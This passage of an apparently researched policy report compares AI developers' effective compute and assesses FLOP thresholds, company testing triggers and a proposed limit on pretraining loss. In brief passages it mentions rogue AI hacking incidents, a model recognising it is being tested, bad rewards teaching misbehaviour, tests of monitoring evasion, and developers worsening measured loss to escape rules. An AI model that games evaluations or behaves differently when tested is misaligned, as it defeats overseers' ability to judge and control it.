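The table assumes that each holder's largest run is proportional to its usable compute. Under this assumption, scale dependence hardly affects the comparison between the medium and large holders, because their usable compute is similar (4.5 and 6 units). The small holder has only 1 unit, and an exponent of 0.39 cuts its share from 4.5% to 2.4%.

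A holder can also choose to change its usable fraction. Dean and Larsen illustrate their plan for slowing AI with two hypothetical disclosures, in which a company cuts the portion of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. The company would own as many chips as before but use less than a third as much compute to develop better models.

### Mistakes in the conversion

**Counting a shared gain as an advantage.** Suppose two holders have 60 and 40 units of compute, and efficiency improved sixfold across the industry last year. An analyst who has figures only for the larger holder might multiply its 60 units by six and leave the other's 40 unchanged. The larger holder's calculated share would rise from 60% to 90%, although both became more efficient by the same factor. The multiplier must be the ratio between the holders' efficiencies, or the annual rate of progress raised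 to the power of the lag between them in years.

An analyst can mistakenly count the same gain in both hardware and software. For example, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can nearly halve the chip-hours needed for a training run. If the analyst measures stocks and utilisation at 8-bit speed, the usable fraction already includes this gain. Multiplying by two again for software efficiency makes the developer look four times as productive as a rival that still uses 16-bit numbers, when it is only about twice as productive.

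Estimates based on prices are especially prone to double counting. Aschenbrenner infers efficiency gains partly from developers' prices, noting for instance that Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 57 to 85 times less than the original GPT-4 and performed nearly as well. Cheaper chips, higher utilisation and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so an analyst who has already counted newer chips in the stock would count them again by treating the whole price drop as an efficiency gain.

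**Applying a training multiplier to inference.** Aschenbrenner estimated that the inference cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark had fallen nearly 1,000-fold in under two years, and warned that training efficiency may not have improved as much. Training and inference efficiency can easily improve at different rates. If better data lets a developer train a model of the same size on a third of the tokens, training takes a third of the compute, but each answer takes as much compute as before.

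Hardware for running AI also needs different units from hardware for training it. Epoch AI notes that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, and Dean switches to memory bandwidth when estimating how many AI researchers a company could run. Dean's hypothetical specialised inference chip for 2027 counts as 100 H100s by arithmetic speed but 200 by bandwidth, so a fleet of 10,000 equals one million H100s by the first measure and two million by the second. Calculating a share of the world's capacity to run AI requires separate figures for stock, usable fraction and efficiency from those used for training.

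**Comparing a stock of chips with a single run.** A stock of chips is measured in FLOP per second and a training run in total FLOP, so comparing them requires a time period. Dean estimates that OpenAI had about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to spend in 2024, of which its largest pretraining run took about 3 × 10²⁶, or 12%. A rival with a fifth of OpenAI's compute could have matched that run by devoting 60% of its compute for the year to it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that China can build competitive models with much less total compute than the United States, because American companies spend only a fraction of theirs on training frontier models. In RAND's view, China's compute shortage is a bigger obstacle to deploying AI widely, trying many approaches and supporting several strong companies at once.

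A related slip, which Epoch AI warns against, is to credit a laboratory with all of its parent company's chips.

### How large an efficiency gap overturns a compute gap

If two holders can use the same fraction of their chips, the smaller one needs an efficiency advantage as large as the other's compute advantage to match its effective compute. Differences in usable fraction can raise or lower the required advantage, and scale-dependent efficiency gains raise it. The last column assumes that run size is proportional to compute.

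| Larger holder's compute, as a multiple of the smaller's | Efficiency advantage needed, equal usable fractions | Smaller holder's usable fraction is twice as high | Equal fractions, gains grow as C^0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | none (0.75 is enough) | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 158 |

Estimated efficiency gaps among leading developers range from about threefold to fivefold, enough to outweigh most of the compute gaps between them. A tenfold compute gap would probably outweigh the difference in efficiency, unless the smaller holder also used a much larger share of its hardware for training. A hundredfold gap would outweigh almost any difference in method that anyone has measured across a broad range of tasks.

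The gap between the United States and China depends on whether compute is counted by country or by developer. *Why America Wins* gives the United States about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, so China as a whole would need methods five times as efficient to match the United States. If China pooled most of its chips in one project, as in *AI 2027*, methods 1.5 to 2 times as efficient would be enough to match the leading American company. In August 2026, though, the AI Futures Project saw no sign of such pooling. The article put OpenAI's share of the world's compute at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. On those figures, DeepSeek would need methods 5 to 10 times as efficient to match OpenAI.

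## Compute thresholds and direct measures of capability

Outsiders lack the data to calculate effective shares precisely, but regulators still have to decide which models to examine. So far, lawmakers have mostly relied on raw FLOP.

### FLOP counts in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as 机器之心 notes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and a similar one in Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California reserves its heavier duties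 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

If each H100 sustains 400 trillion FLOP/s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 of them for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 is above both thresholds. Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below both, although it scored only two points lower than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Estimates for GPT-5 itself range from about 6 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so outsiders can't be sure whether it reaches the American threshold of 10²⁶.

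As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold, while better training methods let increasingly capable models stay under it. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track one level of capability would have to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

### Large gains from little compute

Periodic updates could fix the drift that comes from better pretraining. But Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that the changing mix of training methods is the deeper problem. When the European law was being drafted, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, so a single total was fairly informative about a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a similar point about laws that treat larger pretraining runs as the path to more advanced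 AI.

The article's main example is OpenAI's o1, which probably started from GPT-4o. The extra reasoning training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This training and longer thinking time together raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77% and on the hardest MATH problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the same compute spent on more pretraining would barely have changed either score. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

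Under a legal compute threshold, o1 would count as having at most 1.1 times the compute of GPT-4o. It scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capability index. At Ho and colleagues' slope of about nine points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would correspond to roughly 50 times the compute. This conversion is loose because the slope comes from a different version of the index and some of the gain comes from longer thinking. Even so, a factor of 1.1 is clearly far too low as a measure of the capability gain.

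Training compute totals leave out some of the compute behind a model's capability. When a model is distilled from a larger one, a count of its own training omits the compute used to train the larger model. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly this way, using a larger model called Behemoth. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it. The European rules would count that compute, but President Biden's now-defunct executive order did not. Neither policy counts the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Tools also add capability after training, as when Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files and other programs.

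### Anthropic's call for a lower threshold

Anthropic supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. That month it also proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Its disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP strengthened the case for a lower threshold, since the American threshold might exclude frontier models.

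Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the technology investor David Sacks's objection that a federal bill with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a bill he says Anthropic wrote, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The worry is reasonable for a threshold based on compute alone, since a well-funded start-up can rent 3,200 H100s. A revenue floor like California's would exempt most start-ups, but also any small company that trained a dangerous model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold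 offsets only about 15 months of progress.

The better argument for thresholds is that they are easy to apply. Epoch AI points out that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that auditors can check the figure afterwards, and that it is comparable across organisations. Direct tests are expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Nobody could run such a test on every model, so regulators need some way to choose which models to test. A low threshold is better for this than a high one, because wrongly including a model only leads to some extra checks, while a wrongly excluded model may go untested.

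### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year set the interval at a twofold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. The table converts these increases into time, assuming that each year training compute grows fivefold and efficiency improves sixfold. The range in the table assumes that efficiency improves between 2-fold and 50-fold a year.

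| Developer | Increase that triggers tests | Time between tests | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 2.4 months | 1.5–3.6 |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 4.9 months | 3.0–7.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 6.3 months | 3.9–9.3 |

A developer that underestimated its own efficiency gains could therefore test half as often as its policy specified. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly guarded against this by also calling for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

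OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their fixed multiples in 2025. Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger when it revised its policy in 2024. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview under the policy, it was tracking progress with its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. Companies have begun to measure a model's abilities instead of inferring them from its training.

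### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed another direct measure, the log-perplexity of a model after pretraining. This is the same quantity as pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/D) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_D)

D is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero.

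Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees several advantages in using loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it might give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for.

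Pachocki published OpenAI's own loss figures, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model has reached 0.732. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That expectation is a guess, because the curve shows how loss fell but not which abilities appear at which level.

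Pachocki names four weaknesses of pretraining loss as a measure, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Loss is hard to compare across laboratories, gives little information about specific dangers and leaves out progress after pretraining. Its lowest achievable value is also unknown, so nobody can tell how much improvement remains.

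### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of objections. The first is that a loss limit could block the wrong models, because loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Loss and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so anyone who followed only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

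Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models improve without a reduction in loss. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, a limit on how low loss can go could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and developers barred from better pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

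Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate decays near the end of a run, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. The finished product would be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by weakening its product or lying.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to some tokens in the test text, so the formula would give it an infinite loss. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble deciding whether an unusual tokenizer was a trick or an honest design choice. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would set a standard that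 developers could then improve.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better on alignment, but Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The model with the best score was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

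The main objection to using loss to compare holders is that each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The losses of the best internal models, 0.225 at Anthropic and 0.732 at OpenAI, therefore don't show which company is ahead. Tokenizers alone can cause large differences. If tokens were 9% longer on average, the same text would contain fewer of them, and GPT-4's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.99, the same as GPT-3.5's, even if GPT-4 predicted the text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would solve the tokenizer problem.

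### Five tests of a measure

| Test | Compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to outsiders | Chips, roughly; single runs, poorly | Only if the developer publishes it | Yes, for released models |
| Available before training | Yes, as a plan | Only as a forecast | Only as a forecast |
| Comparable between holders | Yes, with common counting rules | Not at present | Yes, with the same tests and settings |
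| Hard to game | Partly; work can move to uncounted stages | No | Hard to lower, easier to raise |
| Informative about unreleased models | Limits what a holder could train | Only if the developer publishes it | Only with access to the model |

How much gaming matters depends on what a developer has to gain. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its models look weak, and loss is the easiest of the three measures to worsen. Developers seeking investors have the opposite incentive and can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A measure that works well as a legal limit may therefore work less well for ranking companies.

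A capability index is the best of the three measures for comparing what released models can do, but compute is the only one a regulator can use before a model exists. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with such an index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

An index of released models can show stable competition while one laboratory pulls ahead with unreleased models. Kaplan's published figures, as reported by 机器之心, show how quickly this can happen at a single company.

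| Internal Claude model | Score | Difference from Fable 5.2, the best released model (179.4) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | −3.6 |
| September 2026 | 181.8 | +2.4 |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | +6.9 |

Anthropic's best released score rose by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while its best internal score rose by 10.5 points between August and November. At nine points per tenfold increase in compute, the November gap between its best internal and released models corresponds to about six times the effective compute. Suppose a rival is 8 points behind the best released model and has nothing better in reserve. The public index implies an eightfold gap in effective compute, but the gap to the internal model is about 45-fold. These figures come from one company's scores for its own models over only three months. Other laboratories may also have stronger models in reserve. Anthropic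 has no index score for OpenAI's best internal model, so even the leading companies can't tell which of them is ahead.

A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so its advantage may grow before any outsider can test the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admit embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test such models. Until these evaluators publish results, outsiders will know only the loss and index scores that the companies choose to disclose.

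Chips are harder to hide because analysts can estimate a company's stock from power supplies, suppliers' revenue and cloud bills without the company's cooperation. That stock limits how many large training runs and experiments the company can carry out. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could in principle have supported more than 50 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

However, one such run needs only about 0.16% of the chips sold by then. backslashN argues that this is a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, such as the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, because a small unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a frontier model. Vladimir Nesov replies that the problem depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three,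 so matching it would still take around 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip count can identify the few companies able to do many such runs, but it can't rule out a single run by someone with far fewer chips.
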